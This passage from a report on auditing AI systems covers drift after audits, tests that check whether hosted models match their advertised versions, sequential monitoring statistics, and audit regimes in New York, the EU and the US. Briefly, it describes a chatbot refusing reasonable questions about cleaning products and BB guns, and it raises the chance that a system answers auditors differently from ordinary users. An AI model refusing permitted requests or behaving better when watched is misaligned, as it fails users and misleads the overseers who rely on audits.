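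A regulator with the power to demand records could get a rough estimate by choosing 50 organisations at random from a register of those that use face recognition and asking each for its latest error rates, its threshold and the reason for the last change. If half of them had never measured their errors, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points either way. Few places have such a register, so the regulator might first have to find out which organisations use face recognition.

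## Detecting change after the audit

The National Physical Laboratory tested one version of Cognitec's software on one set of photographs. The results for a threshold of 0.8 stopped applying whenever the police changed the threshold, and they do not apply to the Idemia software that replaced Cognitec's. Any audit verdict can stop applying in this way, because it covers a particular version of a product with particular settings, inputs and users. The firm relying on the verdict may not know that something has changed.

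### Four causes and the records that reveal them

Auditors use the word drift for a change over time that makes earlier test results unreliable. In the supermarkets it could have four causes.

| Cause | Example | Records that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Winter hats, or a new camera above the door | Brightness and face size in each frame, the share of visitors whose faces the camera failed to capture |
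| Changed users | Guards approve alerts without looking | Time between an alert and the guard's decision, the share of alerts that guards dismiss |
| Changed configuration | A manager lowers the threshold or doubles the watchlist | A log of every setting, with the date, the old and new values and the person responsible |
| Altered or withdrawn component | The supplier installs a new matcher | The version number in each result, the supplier's notices, scores on a fixed set of test pictures |

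A rise in wrong alerts could come from any of these. To narrow it down, the chain could run the same 1,000 test pictures through the system every week. No guard is involved in this test, so a shift in the scores points to the software or its settings. If the log shows no new setting, a change by the supplier is the likely cause. If the scores stay the same while wrong alerts increase, the chain should look at its doors, shoppers and guards.

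Even a firm that changes its own product can struggle to trace the effects. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated changes to the product were responsible. On 4 March, for example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the assistant's code worse, and removed the instruction four days later.

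Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its tests. The underlying model and the API had not changed, so an auditor who monitored only those would have found nothing wrong.

### How a supplier's update reaches the product

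*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses who can respond when something goes wrong in a chain of AI suppliers. An update to a base model or its training data can bring new errors or biases into a product, and the firm using the product may neither know about the update nor be able to reverse it. The firm can then blame the supplier while the supplier blames how the firm integrated the model, and few supply chains have records good enough to settle the dispute.

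An update can do harm even if the supplier regards it as an improvement. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's maker has ruled out those topics. In experiments reported in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), making an upstream model satisfy certain definitions of fairness also changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models built on it, even when those models used a different definition.

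Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and says early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. A supplier can also withdraw a component, as happened when the Argentine start-up Belo lost access to Claude.

Hopkins and colleagues analyse how updates spread but do not measure how often they cause harm. Davis and colleagues give an example of severe harm from aviation, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to incident analyses, the causes included an update to the control software that went into service without adequate review. They also included pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors, which testing the software alone would have missed.

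### Recognition services from 2020 to 2022

The first large record of changes in suppliers' AI services is old, but it covers kinds of recognition service that integrators still rent. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial services at intervals between 2020 and 2022 and collected 1,761,417 results. They tested three services on each of six tasks, including recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and objects in pictures. The services came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

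Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. The most instructive results come from 2,000 recordings of single digits spoken by people with US, French or German accents.

| Service | Accuracy in 2020 | Accuracy in 2021 | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 74.7% | 78.0% | 20.6% of its answers were different |
| Google | 30.1% | 54.3% | The accuracy gap between accents widened |
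| Microsoft | 82.7% | 81.1% | Its average confidence score rose by about 32 points where the answer stayed the same |

IBM's average improved by 3.3 points, but over a fifth of its answers changed, so as many as 8.6% of the recordings could have gone from right to wrong. A firm that had adapted its software to IBM's old mistakes would have had new ones to handle.

The rise in Microsoft's confidence scores could do more damage. The exam firm sends transcripts with low confidence scores to a person for review. If every score rose by 30 points, many bad transcripts would pass the threshold and go unreviewed without the firm noticing.

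On a larger set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy was 98.3% in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022. An auditor who tested only in 2020 and 2022 would have reported a stable service and missed that it made about five times as many errors in 2021.

Most of the services that recognise facial emotions hardly changed. In the main study, Chen and colleagues tested only two or three times, on standard public datasets, so they could not tell when or why most changes happened.

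### Does a hosted model match its published weights?

An auditor can apply a stricter test to open-weight language models by comparing a hosted copy with the published weights. Companies that host these models may quantise them, storing the weights less precisely to save money. They may also fine-tune the models or add a hidden watermark to the text the models generate.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared hosted copies of four of Meta's Llama models with the originals. In one test they gave both versions the opening words of 25 Wikipedia passages, collected an average of ten continuations of each, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same character. The distance between the two versions is:

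distance = (average match within the original's answers) + (average match within the hosted copy's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If two answers from the original share 12 characters on average, two from the hosted copy share 14, and one from each share 10, the distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculate the distance each time, and count how often it is at least 6.

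Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served the models, in summer 2024. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from the original model at both of two normal levels of precision, and eleven did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

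Each test cost less than a dollar. But a different model is not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The test shows that a benchmark result for the published model may not apply to the hosted one, so an integrator should test the copy it rents.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for when a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The risk is greater when a customer buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined such resellers and used Gao and colleagues' test as a second check on three of them. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers statistically different from those of the official versions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service,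 because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for this with 16 models from ten families and tries to estimate the share of requests that went to another model. A different default instruction or randomness setting also changes the answers, so an auditor could wrongly accuse an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes partial substitution from a difference in settings by looking at individual answers. A difference in settings tends to shift the whole batch, whereas partial substitution leaves some answers that look unusual for the advertised model.

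### Tracking hosted models over time

Like any other audit, a single identity test can be out of date the next day if the provider changes the model. Providers often offer version pinning, which lets customers request a named version that is supposed to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have had no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same.

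Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and asked for a single token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

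Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. If changes came at random and at that rate on every endpoint, 58% of endpoints would change at least once in the year after an audit. The changes are described as suspected because the providers did not confirm them. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

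Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. The method looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. A tiny change to the model's weights can make one word more likely, and the model then gives that word every time.

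The method uses five such prompts, each sent three times. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two words will give the same word all three times on a quarter of prompts, but on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. Customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model without knowing it had been replaced.

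Both papers estimate the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| What the auditor compares | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | $332 |
| Whole answers, with Gao and colleagues' test | $146 |
| One word on undecided prompts | $2.20 |
| Probabilities for one token | $0.14 |

At these prices, even the small exam firm could afford to monitor any language model it rented. But the two cheapest methods detect almost any change, including harmless ones such as new hardware, and don't show whether the product has got worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method to decide when a fuller investigation is needed.

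### Auditing as continual monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a continuous audit, which they describe as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a property the system must keep, such as a limit on unfairness. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating the constraint, and someone intervenes when that risk becomes too high. The findings then inform the next update of the model.

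This approach is attractive because it doesn't assume the system has stayed the same since it was tested, and it accounts for labels that arrive late or not at all. But it needs a measurable constraint, and Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that trusted specifications are lacking, especially for safety. Theirs is a position paper, so it describes the kinds of statistics that could be used but not a procedure an auditor could follow.

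The Conformal Fairness method audits a model with a held-out set of cases that must be "exchangeable" with the calibration data, meaning that if the two sets were shuffled together, nobody could tell which cases came from which. Drift can easily break this assumption, so an auditor would have to keep checking it.

Someone still has to judge the monitoring results, and a firm that monitors its own product has a reason to explain warnings away. The original audit criterion should therefore specify the constraint being monitored, what triggers an alarm, and how to respond to one.

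### A significance test that can run every day

Repeating an ordinary significance test is a bad way to monitor a product. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the bank tested a fresh sample of chatbot answers every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93).

Sequential tests avoid this problem, as the wildlife study's confidence sequences do. Suppose the bank's criterion is that its chatbot misstates a fee in at most 1% of answers about fees. Staff check answers chosen at random, and X is 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A running score, W, starts at 1. After each answer, the bank multiplies W by:

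1 + L(X − p₀)

Here p₀ is the permitted error rate, 1%, and L controls how strongly the score reacts. The bank raises an alarm when W reaches 1/a, where a is the chance of a false alarm the bank will accept. With a = 5%, the alarm goes off at 20.

The best L depends on the problem the bank most wants to catch. For a true error rate p₁ of 3%, it is:

L = (p₁ − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₀)] = 0.02 / 0.0099 ≈ 2.02

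Each wrong answer then multiplies W by 3, and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.98. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the multiplier averages 1. W therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however long he plays. The bank can therefore check W every day, or after every answer, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test is still at most 5%.

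If the true error rate is 3%, the logarithm of W grows by an average of 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln 0.9798 ≈ 0.0132 per answer. Detection requires the logarithm to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 230 labelled answers. In practice, the average number needed is nearer 260 because W usually jumps past 20 instead of hitting it exactly.

The guarantee holds only if the bank chooses L before it sees the answer in question, and if the chance that the next answer is wrong never exceeds 1% while the system complies, whatever the earlier results. Random sampling helps to meet the second condition. If staff chose interesting conversations to check, or a single faulty page of fees caused a run of errors, the alarm could go off even if the long-run error rate was acceptable.

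The figure of 230 cases also applies only if the error rate was already 3% when the test began. At a rate of 1%, W tends to shrink, and after 1,000 answers it would typically be about 0.0001. If the rate then rose to 3%, the alarm would take around 930 further answers. The bank can prevent this delay by resetting W to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a CUSUM chart, a method from the 1950s. The chart detects the rise in fewer than 200 answers on average, whenever the rise starts. But the bank loses its lifetime guarantee and should expect a false alarm roughly every 2,600 answers, or about twice a year if it checks 20 answers each working day.

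### Late and missing labels

At 20 answers a day, 230 labels take about 12 working days to collect. If a specialist takes two weeks to judge whether each answer was right, the alarm comes two weeks later. In the meantime, a chatbot that answers 5,000 fee questions a day would give 100 extra wrong answers every day.

Labels that are missing at random only slow the test down, but the test can miss a change if wrong answers are more likely to go unlabelled. Suppose the true error rate is 3%, but reviewers skip half the wrong answers because they are hard to judge, and only a tenth of the right ones. The error rate among the labelled answers is then 1.7%. With L = 2.02, W tends to grow only when that rate is above about 1.8%, so the alarm might never go off.

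The bank should also process the randomly chosen answers in the order it sampled them, waiting for any late labels. Complaints arrive quickly and nobody reports a correct answer, so if the bank updated W with each complaint as it came in, the score would rise sharply on a biased set of cases. If an answer is still unlabelled after a fixed period, the bank could count it as wrong, as in the supermarkets' evidence rule.

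Where there are no labels, the bank can monitor confidence scores or the topics customers ask about. Changes in these can prompt a human check but cannot replace one. The confidence scores of Microsoft's speech service rose in 2021 as its accuracy fell, so a monitor that treated confidence as a sign of quality would have reported an improvement.

### When to audit again

Rather than audit once a year, the supermarkets would do better to agree beforehand on which events require a new test and how much of the audit to repeat. A yearly audit is the simplest rule, but it could leave a fault in place for almost 12 months.

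| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new matcher | Run the fixed pictures and the volunteers through both versions before switching |
| The fixed test changes without any notice | Ask the supplier for an explanation and count wrong alerts for a week |
| Someone moves the threshold | Measure wrong alerts and misses again |
| The watchlist grows by half | Measure wrong alerts per visit again |
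| The sequential test raises an alarm | Suspend the verdict until someone finds the cause |
| The supplier withdraws the matcher | End the verdict and audit the replacement |
| A year has passed | Repeat the full audit, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The fixed test should include faces that score just above or below the threshold, since these are the first to cross it when the software changes. The chain should compare individual results as well as the average, and IBM's answers illustrate why. It should also withhold the pictures from the supplier where possible, so that the supplier can't tune the matcher to them.

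Version pinning gives the supermarket chain time to do all this, but it can also delay security fixes, and the supplier will eventually retire the old version. A contractual right to be told about changes helps only if the notice arrives while both versions are available. Thirty days' notice would probably be enough for the chain to run its tests, but not to find another supplier.

Rollback means returning to the last version that passed. A firm can easily roll back its own settings, as Anthropic did when it removed the instruction to be less wordy. A chain that rents its matcher can roll back only if the supplier keeps the old version running, and it should practise the switch before it has to make one. If the old version is no longer available, the safe fallback may be to turn the alerts off and let the guards work without them.

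These checks differ enormously in cost. An automatic check of a rented language model costs a few dollars a year. If the bank's staff check 20 answers a day and spend three minutes on each, that takes an hour a day, or about 250 hours a year. AstraZeneca's audit, which covered the governance of a whole company, took about 2,000 hours. Because a full audit is too expensive to repeat after every software update, but reckless to rely on after several, the cheap checks should run all the time and their results should determine when to pay for the expensive ones.

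There is still a case for the yearly audit, because triggers depend on logs that the firm keeps itself, and a slow decline in the guards' attention may never set one off. An outside auditor can check whether the monitoring worked, including whether anyone ignored an alarm.

### Comparing the audit with ordinary use

A system may respond differently to auditors than to ordinary users, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars performed differently in emissions tests than on the road. An auditor should therefore compare the audit results with a random sample of cases from normal use during the same period, recorded before anyone knew which cases would be sampled.

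Reviewers could grade the answers the bank's chatbot gave the auditor mixed together with those it gave customers, without knowing which were which. If 8% of the audit answers and 12% of the customer answers were wrong, the auditor would need about 880 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two sets of questions must be comparable, because customers may ask harder questions than auditors do. To make them comparable, the auditor could remove personal details from a sample of customers' questions, resend them through the audit account and compare the new answers with those the customers received. The auditor should also resend some of the questions through an ordinary account to see how much the answers normally vary.

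A difference would not prove cheating, because the auditor's account might have a newer version or different default settings, just as the changes to Claude Code reached different users at different times. But until the bank can explain the difference, the audit's error rate applies only to the auditor's account, and the verdict should be based on the answers that customers received.

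## Reporting, correcting and enforcing: what audits have changed

Readers usually see only part of an audit report, long after the test. A buyer may see one page a year later, when the auditor has gone and the supplier has updated the software twice. Auditors therefore have to state the report's limits in the report itself and specify who should repair what.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose the supermarket chain's auditor decided before the test began that it would last 12 weeks, and finished it in May. All the figures in the table are invented.

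| Part of the report | Entry for the supermarkets |
|---|---|
| Scope | From the door camera to the guard's decision, in all forty shops, 1 March to 23 May |
| Version | Matcher 7.2, alert software 3.4, threshold 0.82, 6,100 people on the watchlist |
| Criterion | The limits on wrong alerts, wrong approaches, misses and group differences, as written down in January |
| Evidence | 3 million visits, every alert picture checked by two outside reviewers, 100 volunteers |
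| Results and uncertainty | 8.4 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits (95% interval 7.4 to 9.5); guards approached the visitor in 5 of 252 wrong alerts; the system detected 85 of 100 volunteers (76% to 91%) |
| Exclusions | The matcher's internals, because the supplier refused access; the car-park cameras, because they were not yet running |
| Verdict | Pass on wrong alerts and wrong approaches, inconclusive on misses and group differences, so inconclusive overall |
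| Required corrections | The head of security replaces 340 poor watchlist photographs by 30 June and sends the auditor the new ones |
| Retest | 200 new volunteers by 30 September, or earlier if the supplier changes the matcher |

Recording the software version takes a few minutes and may matter most to later readers, who can compare it with the version now running. An audit report should also give the reason for each exclusion, because a matcher that the supplier refused to open is more worrying than a camera that nobody had switched on.

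A correction needs an owner, a deadline and evidence that the work is finished. If the report's only recommendation were to "improve the quality of the watchlist", the chain could comply by holding a meeting about photographs, much as the forensic laboratories met a standard that required them to "consider" things.

The retest has to measure wrong alerts as well as check that the fault is fixed. Better photographs should help the system recognise banned visitors, but the chain might also be tempted to lower the threshold, which would produce more wrong alerts. The rate is already close to the limit, at 8.4 per 100,000 visits. The size of the retest matters too. With 200 new volunteers, the system would clear the 80% limit if it detected 180 of them. If it detected 170, the same 85% as before, the interval would still extend just below 80%, and the chain would have paid for a second inconclusive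 result.

The auditor who will check a correction should not design it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the objectivity of an AI developer's evaluator deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. The article discloses that her company sells this kind of assessment. The auditor can describe the fault and the evidence that would show it has been repaired, and let the chain choose how to repair it.

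### How a narrow pass turns into a general one

Imagine that the auditor's summary contains this statement:

> The system met the limit on wrong alerts in forty shops between March and May, using matcher 7.2 and a threshold of 0.82. The auditors reached no conclusion on missed visitors or on differences between ethnic groups.

The integrator then puts this on its website:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our face-recognition system is accurate and fair.

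The second statement leaves out the version, the threshold, the shops and the dates. It also presents an inconclusive result on fairness as a pass. A hospital that bought the system for its entrance would have no reason to suspect any of this. Its visitors, cameras and watchlist would also differ from the supermarkets'.

Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside an audit's scope. She wants buyers to ask about the assessor's identity and qualifications, and to find out which safeguards the work covered and which it skipped.

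Publishing the whole report helps, but few buyers will read it. The auditor could also write one sentence for public use that states the main exclusion, and the contract could forbid the audited firms from advertising the result in any other words. The ban would have to cover the integrator and the supplier as well as the supermarket chain, or the firm with the most to gain from the second statement could still print it.

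### Gender Shades and the re-audit

Reports can also change the product. The best-known case concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In spring 2017 they ran these through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The study named the companies and reported that all three services misclassified under 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

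Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same error, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
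| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The named companies improved a great deal, while in 2018 Amazon's service was about as bad for darker-skinned women as IBM's and Face++'s had been a year earlier. Public naming probably contributed to this difference. But the named companies were not chosen at random, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much those two had improved without being named. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have become better at recognising politicians facing the camera without improving as much on other kinds of photographs.

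IBM's results support repeating tests independently. When IBM tested its new version, using different pictures from the re-audit's, it measured an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the re-audit measured 17%. Amazon disputed the result for its own product, arguing that the researchers had not used the current version and that labelling a face's gender is a different task from recognising whose face it is.

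The second objection is right, and it limits what a shop or a police force can learn from either audit today. In December 2019 NIST published a test of 189 face-matching algorithms. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some developers have since built matchers whose accuracy varies less between groups, as the National Physical Laboratory's tests of Cognitec and Idemia showed, but a buyer still has to find out which developers have done so.

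The repairs also did not carry over reliably to related products. Lewicki and colleagues still found large gaps between groups in age estimation in 2023. Metzger and colleagues found them in speech recognition in 2026, six years after Koenecke and colleagues had named five suppliers whose systems had such gaps. Public audits seem to work best at correcting the specific faults they report in the products they examine.

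### Which audits lead to action

Gender Shades is famous partly because few audits have had such an effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked for the effects of audits across academia, journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. Their academic sample alone contains 341 studies from 2018 to 2022. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Recalls, redesigns, bans and changes in company policy were fairly uncommon.

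Not all of the 341 papers tried to change a product, so the finding is less damning than it may sound. Some are commentary on auditing or proposals for new methods. Even some tests of particular systems examined a substitute for the actual product. One audit of Proctorio, which makes software for supervising exams, tested the open-source code underneath the commercial product. Such a study may find a real fault, but the company can easily reply that its own version is different.

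Birhane and colleagues connect an audit's effect to its design, its methods and the institution around it. They divide the work into four stages: finding out what harm to look for, setting the standard, testing the system, and communicating the result to people who can use it. Academics get credit for the testing and may stop there. Communicating the result can mean presenting the evidence to a regulator, the public or the company's own engineers, which takes skills that a conference paper does not require.

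An auditor's relationship to the company also affects the audit's aims. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the company, even if they work for an outside consultancy, and external if they don't. Internal auditors tend to work towards limiting the company's liability, while external auditors can choose what to audit on behalf of the people it affects.

The review is a few years old, and its academic search concentrated on computing conferences. It left out general journals such as *PNAS*, where Koenecke and colleagues published, so it may have missed some of the most widely read audits. It is still the best evidence that measuring a problem well does not by itself get the problem fixed. A law requiring companies to commission audits and publish the results might lead to more fixes.

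### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that published an impact ratio of 0.5 would have complied, although a lawyer might use the figure in a suit under another law. The audit also does not test whether the tool picks good candidates. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English.

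*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, examined what employers did in the law's first months. For the study, 155 student investigators looked for the documents from 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used an automated tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. The rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or counts for more than anything else in the decision. An employer that decides its tool is not covered need not tell anyone. The title refers to this problem. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt, or has merely persuaded itself that it is.

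The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the power to request information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the agency had used that power between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one.

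The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), attributes much of the problem to employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An agency that looks for violations by reading published audits will mostly check employers that complied. Complaints cannot make up for this, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her does not know to complain.

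DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The city's promise and a law firm's advice are weak evidence that anything has changed. One simple fix would be to require every large employer to report each year whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a violation that the agency could detect.

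### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter than New York's law in several ways. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission designates these services by name, so it is clear which ones are covered. The auditor examines whether each service has met its duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing the risks created by its recommendation algorithms.

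The auditor must give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the report must recommend corrections and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify that decision and describe what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit, but may remove confidential material. An auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year.

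The first reports appeared in late 2024. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on even one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that missed one reporting requirement could therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that ignored a serious risk to children. The supermarkets' narrow pass raised the opposite problem, but in both cases readers need the conclusion on each requirement.

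The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021), while the law was still a draft, that this could let platforms capture their auditors. A regulator could test whether this has happened by re-examining a random sample of the auditors' conclusions, as the Gujarat trial did with pollution readings. Counting positive opinions is not enough, because either a lenient auditor or a compliant platform could explain them.

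Enforcement has so far depended more on the regulator's own work than on audits. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue ticks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. It had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits were published. The fine shows that the Act can hurt a company, but it doesn't show that the audits contributed much.

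### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies less on outside auditors. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life and checking that it still complies. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Deployers must also monitor the system and report problems to the provider.

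For the exam firm, this could mean collecting appeals from colleges, rechecking a random sample of marks and comparing error rates across accents. The Act does not specify a sample size or an error limit. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also does its own initial conformity assessment. The firm could therefore check its product before release and monitor it afterwards without anyone outside the firm assessing it, unless a market surveillance authority decided to investigate.

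The duty to report serious incidents is more specific. Article 73 generally requires a provider to tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for the most widespread or disruptive cases. The Act counts breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and unequal marks for different groups of students might qualify, but a firm that never compared the groups would not know it had anything to report.

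As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties to exam and hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards were late. The latest dates it proposed were 2 December 2027 for uses such as exams and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate. The proposal would also have replaced a planned mandatory template for monitoring with guidance. The exam firm should check the current consolidated text of the Act for its deadline. Waiting until then to start keeping records would be unwise, because monitoring needs a baseline and the firm may not be able to recover transcripts it has deleted.

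### The White House accord

In the United States, the newest commitment to outside assessment concerns only the developers of the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

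- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the corrections.

The arrangement resembles a bank's, and it at least lets the auditor report to someone other than the team under audit. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the agreement asks outsiders to do roughly that.

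The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the six companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and none of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

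Under these deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would check. Its board committee could also meet at the end of January without any external findings to discuss, because even the lightest audit in the proposed assurance levels takes weeks to a few months. The timetable would still make sense if the first board meeting approved the standards and a later one received the auditor's results, but the companies have not promised a second meeting.

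Desai points out that the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from others who would undercut them. Both writers would benefit from stricter rules, which established firms can meet more easily than new ones. Even so, evidence from car inspections, where owners seek out lenient inspectors, suggests that they are right.

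More than 100 researchers and practitioners had already proposed a definition. In AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published 11 days before the signing, they ask that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. They also ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods and the access they had. Finally, they ask each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This last condition would take companies little effort to meet, and readers would learn a good deal from it, because agreement between two evaluators who saw the same evidence is worth more than one favourable report.

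Anthropic presented its arrangement with METR as part of keeping the accord's promise. Under the arrangement's independence rule, evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic. Another signatory could keep the promise equally well by hiring a consultancy for three weeks.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it does not apply to the supermarkets, the exam firm or the bank. It addresses whether model developers' controls work, not how often a finished product makes mistakes.

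### Do weak audit rules get stronger?

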